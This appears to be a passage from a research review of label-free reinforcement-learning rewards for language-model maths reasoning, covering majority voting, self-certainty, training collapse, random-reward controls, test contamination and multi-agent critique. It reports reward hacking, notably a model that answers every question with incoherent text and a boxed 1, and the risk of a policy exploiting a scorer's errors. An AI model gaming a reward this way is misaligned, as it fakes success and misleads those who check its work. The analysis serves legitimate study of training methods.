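After 1,200 steps on *DAPO*, Shafayat and colleagues' model answered every question with some incoherent text followed by a boxed 1. This earns the highest possible reward, because majority voting rewards rollouts for agreeing, whether or not they solve the problem. A question whose majority answer had once been 12 now had a majority answer of 1. That change doesn't fit the theorem, and neither does the incoherent text, since the theorem predicts that outputs ending in the majority answer keep their original relative probabilities.

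One remedy is to have the untrained model vote once on every question and keep those labels for the whole run. When Shafayat and colleagues did this, training was much more stable and reached a similar accuracy. With stored labels, a model that answers 1 to everything gets little reward, because most labels are other numbers. But fixed labels don't protect against every kind of overtraining. In an extreme experiment, He and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 questions and made 1,024 updates from that one batch. The vote reward reached its maximum, but accuracy on all three competition tests fell to zero.

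Stopping training early is simpler. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of *DAPO*, about 170 questions with answers, and stopped at the step where accuracy on them peaked. Scores on the other tests peaked at almost the same step, so one small labelled set was enough to choose when to stop. They could not have used the reward for this, because it was still rising.

### Training on one question at a time

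To see whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes, He and colleagues trained the 1.7B model separately on each of 25 questions from MATH500, for 100 rounds. They used trajectory-level entropy as the reward and sampled eight rollouts per round. They checked whether the greedy answer was correct before and after training.

In 22 of the 25 runs, the correctness of the model's greedy answer did not change, and the model only became more confident in what it already preferred. In two runs the greedy answer went from wrong to right, and in one it went from right to wrong. The result depended on which of the eight rollouts earned the highest reward. In the two runs that improved, the highest-reward rollout was usually correct, even though the greedy answer was wrong at first. In the run that got worse, the highest-reward rollout alternated between correct and incorrect.

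They then trained on six questions for which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, again one at a time, and tested each trained model on two other questions, both of which went from wrong to right. Making a model more confident in a wrong answer to one question can therefore help it with another. But the two test questions were the ones that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so He and colleagues already knew that higher confidence led to the right answer there. Raising confidence could do harm on a question where it favours a wrong answer.

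### Why small question sets hold up

The number of training questions mattered as much as the settings. He and colleagues drew subsets of *DAPO* ranging from 32 to 16,384 questions and trained on each for 600 steps, with 32 questions per step. Runs with 32 or 128 questions stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, none of the 32-question runs collapsed and all of the 512-question runs did.

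The stable runs repeated their questions far more than the others, so repetition did not cause the instability. In 600 steps, the policy went through the 32-question set 600 times and the largest set just over once. He et al. suggest that a small set leads to local overfitting, in which the model memorises a few answers and otherwise changes little. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice that with 512.

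Shafayat and colleagues explain their stable runs on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 more simply. In their account, all rollouts for a question soon agree, and the updates stop. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the rollouts disagree, so training keeps pushing them to agree, and giving the same answer to every question becomes an easy way to do so. This also explains the small divergence, since the policy stops changing when the updates stop. In the 32-question runs, the vote reward quickly approached 1, as this account predicts.

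It also fits an experiment with easier questions. Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of *DAPO*. They chose these questions either by the untrained model's accuracy or by how often its answers agreed with each other, which needs no labels. Accuracy did not collapse with either subset over three passes, which cover about as many questions as one pass through the full set. When they chose by accuracy, the vote reward soon levelled off at about 0.9, which left the policy little to learn from. The final accuracy was close to that from training with true answers on all of *DAPO*. They expect that accuracy could still collapse with more training. Choosing by agreement also leaves out the questions on which the model is least sure, where a label would add the most.

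He and colleagues found further support when they trained on whole datasets. One pass through the larger collections, of 40,000 and 56,000 questions, led to clear reward hacking, while one pass through *DAPO* or an 8,000-question version of MATH did not. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of subsets, because one pass through a larger dataset is also a longer training run.

The most surprising result is that a model improved after training on questions chosen because their majority answers were wrong. He et al. sampled 64 answers to each *DAPO* question from the untrained model and picked 32 questions on which the majority answer was wrong and made up over 40% of the samples. Training labels came from majority votes over eight answers, so one or two were right by chance in a few early steps, but none were after 100 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved, and the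 model did not collapse. Those gains cannot have come from learning the right answers to the training questions. They show that a small training set limits the damage from wrong labels, but not that wrong labels taught the model anything useful about mathematics.

### Using collapse to choose a model

Models differ in how long they can train on self-generated rewards before failing. With majority vote as the reward, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward accuracy was near zero by step 200, while that of a model of the same size trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed above 0.8 throughout. The two models that failed started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned versions that outlasted them. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang and colleagues linked high starting entropy to larger gains from confidence rewards. The results of He and colleagues suggest that high starting entropy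 does not predict how long those gains last.

One proposal is to use the time to collapse to decide which models are worth training with true answers. The Model Collapse Step is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% under a majority-vote reward. In a test of seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 when trained with true answers for one pass through *DAPO*. The Model Collapse Step predicted this gain better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did.

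With settings that hasten collapse, the seven models collapsed after 22, 14, 19, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. He and colleagues estimate that these runs needed less than a fifth of the tokens of full training with labels. The correlation is less informative than it sounds, because three models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted at least 112. That gap could produce a strong correlation even if the measure ranked the models poorly within each group.

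A model that lasts longer is also not necessarily more capable. Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted the 4B version, and a 3B OctoThinker model outlasted its 8B counterpart by about 40 steps. He and colleagues suggest that larger models react more strongly to noisy rewards. If so, the measure reflects how fast a model changes as well as how good its initial answers are.

Finding the Model Collapse Step requires labels, although He and colleagues list it as requiring none. They define it using reward accuracy, which can't be calculated without true answers for at least a sample of the training questions, even when the reward itself uses no labels. A sudden rise in the vote reward or in the KL divergence could be a label-free substitute, since Shafayat and colleagues saw both when their model collapsed, but neither group tested whether the timing of such a rise predicts later gains.

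Reward accuracy also crosses the 1% threshold only at the end of a collapse. When a voted label is right, every reward on that question is right. Reward accuracy can therefore fall below 1% only if the vote is wrong on at least 99% of questions and almost no rollout gives a different wrong answer. Most of the damage has happened by then, so the threshold can help compare models, but developers can't use it to decide when to stop training because it comes far too late.

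### Does collapse always come?

He and colleagues call the eventual collapse of intrinsic rewards inevitable. The theorem does not prove this, so the claim depends on how widely the experiments apply. Self-certainty is a useful test of the claim because it was among the rewards that lasted longest in their experiments and did not collapse in one pass through the *DAPO* data.

*PRISM* (Ghimire, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B for longer, using the settings from the original work on self-certainty. Over 300 steps, or about six passes through the 7,500 MATH questions, accuracy rose sharply and then fell under all three confidence rewards tested. It fell first under the two entropy rewards and last under self-certainty. The model's confidence stayed high as accuracy fell, so it could not be used to detect the decline.

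Their method, also called PRISM, adds an outside scorer. GenPRM-7B is a process reward model that writes out its reasoning before judging each step, and can run code to check it. The reward combines its lowest step score, m, with its score for the whole solution, c, as 2mc/(m + c). A solution with a weakest step of 0.3 and an overall score of 0.6 gets 0.4, so one bad step costs a lot. PRISM normalises this reward and self-certainty separately within each group, then adds the two advantages:

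A = γ · A(self-certainty) + A(process reward)

where γ sets the weight of self-certainty. The table shows accuracy at the end of six passes, without picking the best checkpoint.

| Reward during training | 3B: GSM8K | 3B: MATH500 | 3B: Minerva | 7B: GSM8K | 7B: MATH500 | 7B: Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 68.6 | 57.8 | 9.6 | 57.1 | 61.4 | 12.1 |
| true answers | 84.6 | 67.2 | 25.7 | 67.9 | 72.0 | 34.2 |
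| self-certainty | 1.1 | 12.4 | 0.4 | 46.6 | 69.8 | 36.8 |
| process reward model | 74.6 | 62.0 | 0.4 | 51.4 | 58.0 | 20.2 |
| PRISM | 82.3 | 63.6 | 29.4 | 84.3 | 73.2 | 37.9 |

PRISM stayed stable over a run that ruined the 3B model trained on self-certainty alone. Its process reward model, GenPRM-7B, supplied most of the information about correctness. On MATH500, GenPRM-7B scored a correct solution from the untrained 3B model above a wrong one in 89% of pairs. Self-certainty did so in only 44%, slightly worse than chance. Self-certainty mainly kept the answers in the right format. Without it, the policy gradually stopped putting its final answer in a box, so the answer checker marked those solutions wrong.

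This success is consistent with the claim by He and colleagues, which concerns rewards computed from the policy alone. GenPRM-7B is a separate model, more than twice the size of the 3B policy, and process reward models usually learn from judged steps or an answer key. Ghimire and colleagues acknowledge that the scorer's ability limits PRISM and that a policy could learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

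The stronger evidence that collapse is not inevitable is the 7B run on self-certainty alone. It also lasted six passes over the English part of *DAPO*, more than the voting run that He and colleagues pushed to collapse, and finished well above the untrained model on MATH500 and Minerva, though below it on GSM8K. The larger model or the small KL penalty may have helped. He and colleagues noticed that self-certainty was the only reward for which a penalty seemed to prevent collapse. PRISM's headline advantage over self-certainty, an average of 34 points, came largely from the 3B model that had collapsed. The advantage was 54 points with that model and 14 with the 7B model, where almost all of it was on GSM8K.

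| Reward | Outside information | Model | Training questions | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| majority vote, 8 rollouts | none | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | *DAPO*, about 17,000 | about 1,000 steps, 4 passes | collapse |
| majority vote, 32 rollouts | none | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | *DAPO*, 17,398 | 1,200 steps, 1.1 passes | collapse |
| self-certainty | none | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH, 7,500 | 300 steps, 6 passes | collapse |
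| self-certainty | none | Qwen2.5-7B | *DAPO*, English part | 6 passes | loss on one of three tests |
| PRISM | process reward model | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH, 7,500 | 300 steps, 6 passes | stable |
| PRISM | process reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | *DAPO*, English part | 6 passes | stable |

Other researchers claim to avoid collapse without an outside scorer, which would directly contradict He and colleagues. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) combine a vote over clusters of answers with self-certainty. They normalise the two rewards because one could otherwise swamp the other. A vote reward is 0 or 1, while Ghimire and colleagues measured self-certainty scores from about 16 to 26 on MATH500. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues also apply a penalty, KL-Cov, to the tokens that reduce entropy the most.

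Joarder and colleagues report stable long training and results close to those from training on true answers, in both mathematics and code. Their abstract does not give the number of steps or questions, so the claim cannot be compared with the 1,000 steps of He and colleagues. The two rewards can check each other when the policy gives a rare answer with high confidence or a common one with low confidence. Neither detects a wrong answer that is both common and confident, so the method may well postpone collapse by keeping entropy up without getting better at recognising mistakes.

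Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, use only self-certainty but compare rollouts in more detail. Their method, SIF, sorts the tokens of each rollout from most to least certain and averages self-certainty within several windows along that ranking. A rollout beats another if it scores higher in enough windows, and earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the others. Padding an answer with easy text raises its average over all tokens, but can't raise the score of the window that holds the least certain ones.

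An experiment that rewarded separate parts of the ranking supports this design. Rewarding only the most certain tenth of tokens gave fast early gains and a steep later decline, while rewarding only the least certain tenth preserved more of the improvement. Lu and colleagues trained three models with SIF on MATH and averaged their scores on 12 tests. By the final checkpoint, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had risen from 24.0 to 39.2, compared with 36.1 for training with true answers and 34.5 for the best checkpoint of ordinary self-certainty training. Qwen3-1.7B had risen from 39.2 to 45.3, but its best checkpoint had reached 46.6, so it may already have begun to decline. In their runs, ordinary self-certainty training reduced the validation accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B and a Llama model to zero. The SIF results therefore show that an intrinsic reward can keep helping for longer on 7,500 fairly easy questions,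 but SIF has not been tested over several passes through *DAPO*, where voting failed.

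## Do the reported gains come from the reward?

Papers on label-free rewards usually compare a trained model with the same model before training. But training can also teach the model to write shorter outputs, put its answers in the required box and adapt to the test's prompt, and any of these can raise its score. A fair control changes only the reward and keeps the model, the questions and the number of training steps the same. Training on true answers gives an upper reference point. Each other possible explanation for a gain needs its own control.

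| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The model learned to finish and format its answers | reward the format alone |
| The untrained model had a poor prompt or poor settings | test it with worked examples and recommended settings |
| The algorithm strengthens habits that already help | assign rewards at random |
| The model had memorised the test questions | test on questions written after its pretraining |
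| The effect is specific to one model family | repeat the training on another family |

### Finishing the answer

Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with TTRL, the majority-vote method, on each difficulty level of MATH-500 separately.

| Level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9 | 71.2 | 2,339 | 624 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 76.2 | 2,125 | 614 |
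| 3 | 36.3 | 76.3 | 2,121 | 672 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 58.7 | 1,775 | 784 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3 | 39.2 | 1,751 | 985 |

Before training, the model scored lower on the easiest questions (level 1) than on the middle level, and it wrote its longest outputs on the easiest ones. A lack of mathematical ability would not produce that pattern. Level 1 outputs averaged 2,339 tokens, and the limit was 3,072 tokens per output. If the outputs that ended by themselves averaged 624 tokens, as they did after training, about 70% of the level 1 outputs must have run to the limit. The same calculation for level 5 gives 37%.

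Learning to stop would therefore help most on easy questions, which is where TTRL gained most. Zuo and colleagues instead attribute the smaller gains on hard questions to the model lacking the knowledge to learn from them. Both explanations could be true, and their breakdown can't distinguish between them.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a format reward, given for any output with something in the answer box, right or wrong. The model's MATH-500 accuracy rose by 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 points when the reward was based on true answers. A reward with no information about correctness therefore produced almost half the gain that true answers did.

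### A better prompt instead of training

Worked examples in the prompt can also teach a model how to answer, without changing its parameters. Zhang and colleagues included such prompting as a baseline when they tested EMPO, the semantic-entropy method, on MMLU-Pro.

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, five examples in prompt | EMPO | Gain over prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.8 | 35.3 | 34.1 | −1.2 |
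| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.1 | 46.8 | 50.1 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.7 | 51.4 | 58.8 | +7.4 |

For the 7B model, five examples produced 14.7 of the 18 points that EMPO gained. The 3B model did slightly better with the examples than with EMPO. Since EMPO beat the examples only on the larger model, it may do more than fix the format in larger models. The examples contain human-written reasoning and answers, so this baseline uses five labels where EMPO uses none, but five labels take little work to write.

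The GPQA scores show that the untrained models handled the answer format badly. Guessing among four options would give 25%, but the 3B model scored 11.2% and the 7B model 15.9%. Scores this far below chance are hard to explain unless many outputs contained no readable choice. After training, the 3B model scored 20.6% with EMPO and 17.1% with true answers. Both are still below chance, so EMPO's higher score at that size is weak evidence of greater scientific ability.

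A prompt can make a large difference without including examples. Shao and colleagues made models begin their outputs with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4 to 64.4 on MATH-500 but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a related blog post, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task improved the Qwen model by 19.4% over its default prompt.

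The usual chat format can also lower a base model's score. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) found that Qwen base models scored much worse on MATH-500 with the official chat template, a fixed wrapper around the question, than without it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it had without the template.

### One model, several starting scores

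Different papers report different starting scores for the same model, as we would expect if the baseline depends this much on the prompt. The table gives accuracy on MATH problems before training.

| Model | Zuo and colleagues | Shao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.7 | 36.2 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.7 | 49.4 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5 | 41.6 | not tested |
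| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.6 | 36.8 | not tested |

TTRL and EMPO both brought the 1.5B mathematics model to 73.0. TTRL's gain was 40.3 points and EMPO's was 20.8, because TTRL started from a baseline of 32.7 and EMPO from 52.2. Ranking the methods by gain would therefore mostly reflect the difference in baselines. The equal final scores don't show that the methods are equally good either, because they used different training questions and test settings.

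Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards. In most of them, the scores reported for the untrained models were well below those in Qwen's official releases or in standardised evaluations. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when tested properly. For a fair baseline, the three researchers use the right answer format and parser, the recommended temperature, the same output limit and a few examples in the prompt.

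Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and did not rerun every experiment. Some of Qwen's official scores used examples in the prompt where the papers used none. They reply that training for better reasoning should at least beat a method that needs no training. That is a reasonable standard for a claim about ability, but a developer who can't fit examples into every prompt might still value the training.

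### Random and wrong rewards

A random reward is the most demanding control because it keeps the whole training procedure but removes all information from the reward. Shao and colleagues gave each output a reward of 1 with a probability of 50%, regardless of content. In another run, they kept only questions on which the model's majority answer was wrong and rewarded outputs that gave that answer. The table shows the gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 after 300 steps.

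| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| true answers | 29.1 |
| majority answers of the untrained model | 27.1 |
| true answer to a single question | 26.0 |
| wrong majority answers | 24.1 |
| random | 21.4 |
| answer in a box | 13.8 |

Majority vote added only 5.7 points more than the random control, and true answers added 7.7 more. Measured from the untrained baseline, the vote seems to deliver 93% of the gain from true answers. That baseline is also low, at 49.4. The random control's gain of 21.4 points brings it to 70.8, only six points above the untrained score that Zhang and colleagues measured.

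Random rewards can change accuracy even though they are as likely to penalize a correct output as to favor it, and the average advantage is zero. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO's clipping rule, which stops pushing a token's probability up or down once it has changed by 20%. A token that starts at 0.9 can fall to the lower limit of 0.72 but can never reach the upper limit, which would be 1.08. Clipping therefore blocks some downward pushes on very probable tokens but no upward ones, so on balance training strengthens what the model already tends to write.

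Removing the clipping in any of three ways ended the steady improvement, and accuracy then rose or fell by chance from one run to the next. Qwen2.5-Math-7B benefits from the clipping bias because it often writes Python code, which is useful even though the model cannot run it. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 outputs contained code. Those outputs were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for outputs without code. With random rewards, the share containing code eventually reached 95.6%.

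Code explains only part of the gains. When outputs containing the word "python" earned no reward, the format reward stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers helped as much as before on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues suggest that wrong majority answers are often close to the right ones, and that a model must still produce a readable answer to match them.

Other model families lacked such a habit and gained much less. General Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with true answers, and Llama models stayed flat or got worse with random or wrong rewards. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues conclude that large gains on Qwen models can arise without any real improvement in capability.

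Zuo and colleagues responded by testing TTRL on more model families. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 43.9 to 61.6, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct from 40.8 to 51.0 and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct from 42.3 to 52.4. These gains are much smaller than the 36.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but random rewards probably would not have produced them, since they did little for Llama and OLMo. Shorter or better-formatted outputs could still explain the gains.

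### Had the models seen the test?

Wu and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, that Qwen succeeded because its pretraining data contained the test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often they reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
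| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench, which came out after the model. This is strong evidence that the older tests had leaked into its training data.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the leak explains the gains from random rewards by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long, generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards raised accuracy steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly lowered accuracy. They conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains reported for random rewards.

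The second step of the argument is weaker than the first. Long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more than its novelty, so random rewards could fail on it either because the model hasn't memorised the questions or because the habit they reinforce doesn't help with arithmetic. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation inside the network, but it treats every question that the model went from getting wrong to getting right during training as leaked, when the model may instead have learned to finish its answer.

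*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination account because its training datasets are not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. But that list can't rule out copies in web text, and the test questions could be contaminated even if the training questions are not. The paper's explanation of random rewards also centres on clipping, which, according to the paper, mainly changes the policy's entropy.

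The results on newer tests suggest that both leaks and habits contribute. On AIME 2024, random and wrong rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true answers. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, rewards other than true answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and true answers did clearly better. But leaks do not explain every gain. EMPO raised the same model from 15.1 to 40.4 on Minerva, where Wu and colleagues found almost no sign of memorised questions.

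### Which models tolerate weak rewards?

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. It tests three kinds of weak supervision: very few labelled questions, partly wrong labels, and rewards that use no labels.

Replacing up to 30% of the true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer did little harm in most settings. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science even with 70% wrong labels, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, got worse once half the labels were wrong. Rewards without labels worked in fewer settings. Majority voting helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved at first in science but collapsed after 500 steps. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

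Rahman and colleagues base their proposed explanation on the saturation step, the first step at which the training reward reaches 99% of its highest value. A model that takes longer to get there has more time to learn something transferable, while one that gets there quickly has probably memorised the answers. The table shows results from training on eight labelled questions, and each gain is for one test in the same subject.

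| Subject | Model | Saturation step | Gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 14.5 |
| Science | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | 6.4 |
| Science | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | 1.8 |
| Graph puzzles | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 8.3 |
| Graph puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 10.1 |

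The pattern holds loosely. Llama saturated first in every subject and usually gained less than Qwen. It gained far less on another graph test (1.8 against 19.8), but more on this one.

Rahman and colleagues then asked why some models saturate early. Llama's outputs were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of exploration was not the reason. The researchers had a language model judge whether the reasoning in each correct output supported its answer, a property they call faithfulness. In mathematics, Llama's reasoning was much less faithful. In science, nearly all models scored high, and on graph puzzles Qwen and Llama scored about the same. Only the variety of the faithful outputs matched the results in all three subjects, so faithfulness alone is a weaker predictor than they suggest in their abstract.

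The best evidence comes from changing a model before reinforcement learning. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Base on 43,500 mathematics questions, either with full reasoning traces or with final solutions only. Reinforcement learning with majority voting or with eight labelled questions produced substantial gains only after fine-tuning on full traces. Further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematics made the gains larger but could not replace the traces. The researchers had kept only traces with correct final answers, so the later label-free stage depended on tens of thousands of answers that had already been checked.

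### New ability or better selection?

A model can score higher after training because it solves questions it never could before, or because it more often produces solutions it could already find. Pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts, helps distinguish the two. If training lets the model solve new questions, pass@k should rise even for large k.

EMPO's results suggest that training mostly makes it easier for the model to reach solutions it could already produce, as Zhang and colleagues conclude. On Minerva and another mathematics test, both EMPO and training on true answers raised pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, for k up to 16 or 32. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the model without this training caught up and sometimes did better.

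If training eliminates a rare correct solution, the untrained model can score higher on pass@k at large k. Suppose a model solves one question 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. The trained model is far better for a user who can take only one answer, while the untrained model is better for someone with a program that can check all 256.

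TTRL's ability to beat the original model's majority vote does not show that the correct answers were new, because an answer that loses the vote still counts towards pass@k. According to He and colleagues, TTRL beats the vote even with 1,024 votes per question: the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8%, against 68.1% for single attempts after training. They name the test as AIME 2024, but the scores after training match those that Zuo and colleagues reported for AMC.

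Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how training can improve on the original vote. For each of five Qwen and Llama models, they computed the update that each reward would produce from the same outputs. After they corrected for sampling noise, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the average update from true answers, within the margin of error. The update from a random reward had no consistent relation to the update from true answers.

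The reason is that a batch contains many questions. With 256 questions, a gradient direction they all share adds up 256-fold, while unrelated errors add up only about 16-fold, the square root of 256. A question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, so the rest of the batch could outweigh a wrong label. Errors with a common pattern do not cancel. Flipping 20% of true rewards at random left the direction intact, but flipping the same share according to output length reduced its cosine with the true direction to 0.29, where 1 means identical.

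These measurements cover only questions with both right and wrong outputs, so they leave out questions where every output is wrong but a vote still rewards the most common mistake. They also describe the first update on a batch, before clipping takes effect, so they don't capture the bias behind the gains from random rewards.

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each reward. Of 66 hard MATH-500 questions on which the original majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps of training on votes, about three times as many as resampling alone would change. These questions were not in the training set, so something carried over from other questions. Across MATH-500, accuracy on a single attempt rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with true answers, but the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose by only 2.6 points with votes and 9.9 with true answers. Labels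 thus made more difference on questions where the model usually agreed on a wrong answer. Wilson and colleagues did not train with random rewards, which would have been a useful control for a Qwen model on MATH-500.

### What a few labels buy

In *Spurious Rewards*, training on a single labelled question brought a gain of 26.0 points, only 4.6 more than random rewards did. Rahman and colleagues' results with eight questions are more informative because they cover several models. In mathematics and science, Qwen models learned about as much from eight questions as from 2,048, while Llama models needed at least 512. Choosing the eight questions required an answer key for the whole pool, because the researchers first sampled 16 answers to every candidate question and kept only the questions with between 1 and 15 correct answers.

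Other methods use labels for part of the training set and votes for the rest. *TraPO* (2025) selects reliable voted answers based on how the success rate on each question changes during training. With 10% of the labels, it came close to full supervision. In *DE-Venus*, a framework that includes TraPO, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that some versions with 10% of the labels beat training with all of them. On a business task with a budget of 500 labels, selecting reliable voted answers improved the main measure by up to 14 points.

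Such results need one more control, a run on the labelled questions alone. If training on eight questions can work almost as well as training on 2,048, the unlabelled ones may add little. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) includes this control alongside runs with no labels, all labels, and labels for 20% of the questions, chosen either at random or by the model's uncertainty. On the *DAPO* questions, 20% is still about 3,500 labels.

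A few hundred labels are more useful for deciding when to stop training than as training data. Shafayat and colleagues used about 170 this way. With one answer per question and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error on 170 questions is 3.8 points, which is precise enough to detect a collapse but not to choose between checkpoints a point or two apart. Sampling several answers per question and comparing checkpoints on the same questions reduces the noise. The final score should come from other questions, because picking the best of many checkpoints inflates its score on the questions used to pick it.

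A developer can also use the same labels to check whether the wrong votes are related. If the majority answer is wrong on 40% of 200 labelled questions, there are 80 mistakes to read. The effects of unrelated mistakes should largely cancel out in a large batch, but if most of the 80 come from misreading the same kind of question or from a shared misconception, more unlabelled training will probably reinforce that error.

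## Can discussion between models supply a better reward?

Confidence, semantic grouping and voting can't expose a mistake that the policy makes consistently, but criticism might. When one model proposes a solution and another looks for faults in it, a common wrong answer can lose its reward if the second model finds the error.

CoMAS (Co-Evolving Multi-Agent Systems), which Xue and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, builds on this idea. They argue that verifiers and reward models limit training to tasks where those signals are available, and that with intrinsic rewards each model learns alone. They point out that people improve through discussion without an outside judge for every contribution. They claim that rewards drawn from discussion need no verifier or reward model, suit open-ended problems, let different models train together, and teach skills that carry over to new tasks.

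### From a discussion to a reward

Each agent in CoMAS is a language model with its own parameters. A discussion of one question runs as follows.

1. An agent proposes a solution after reading the question and the last two rounds of discussion.
2. An agent criticises the solution. The prompt asks for every possible error.
3. An agent reads the question, the solution and the criticism, and gives a score. A 3 means that the solution is correct and no objection holds, a 2 that it has minor flaws, and a 1 that it has a fatal mistake.
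4. The solution and the criticism join the discussion, and the next round begins. With four agents there are eight rounds.

The program picks the acting agent at random for each step, so an agent can criticise or score its own solution. With four agents, the same agent plays more than one role in 62.5% of exchanges.

If the score is τ, the rewards are

solver: (τ − 1)/2

critic: (3 − τ)/2

The solver's and critic's rewards always sum to 1, so whatever the solver gains, the critic loses. The scoring agent gets a reward of 0 for any score the program can read and −1 for one it can't, because an unreadable score leaves the solver's and critic's outputs without a reward. The fixed 0 is meant to keep the scoring agent from favoring high or low scores.

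Xue and colleagues give an example with all three scores. The task is to find the length of a copper wire that weighs 22 g, is 0.25 mm thick and has a density of 8.96 g/cm³. The right answer is (22/8.96)/(π × 0.0125²), or about 5,002 cm.

| Solution | Main objection | Score | Solver earns | Critic earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.14 cm | the radius is ten times too large | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5,000 cm | an unnecessary conversion and the rounding | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
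| 4,840 cm | the length should be 2.38 cm | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first exchange worked, although the scoring agent attributed the error to the value of π instead of the radius. The last exchange failed. The solver had miscalculated the wire's cross-section, and the critic gave the correct figure, but within a nonsensical calculation of its own. The scoring agent rejected the whole criticism, so an answer that was 3% too low received twice the reward of the correct answer.

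CoMAS uses REINFORCE++ instead of GRPO because the prompt changes with every turn. REINFORCE++ normalises rewards over a whole batch of an agent's outputs. The formula includes a KL penalty, but its weight is zero in the main runs.

Normalising over the batch has two side effects. A solution to an easy question tends to get a positive advantage just because the question was easy. GRPO would prevent this by comparing solutions to the same question. Also, the scoring agent's reward of 0 is no longer neutral. If every score is 1 or 3, each exchange produces rewards of 1, 0 and 0. With outputs of equal length, the advantages are +1.41 for the winner and −0.71 for both the loser and the scoring agent. Unless the code normalises each role separately, training discourages valid scores, though less than invalid ones.

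### Small gains and one large one

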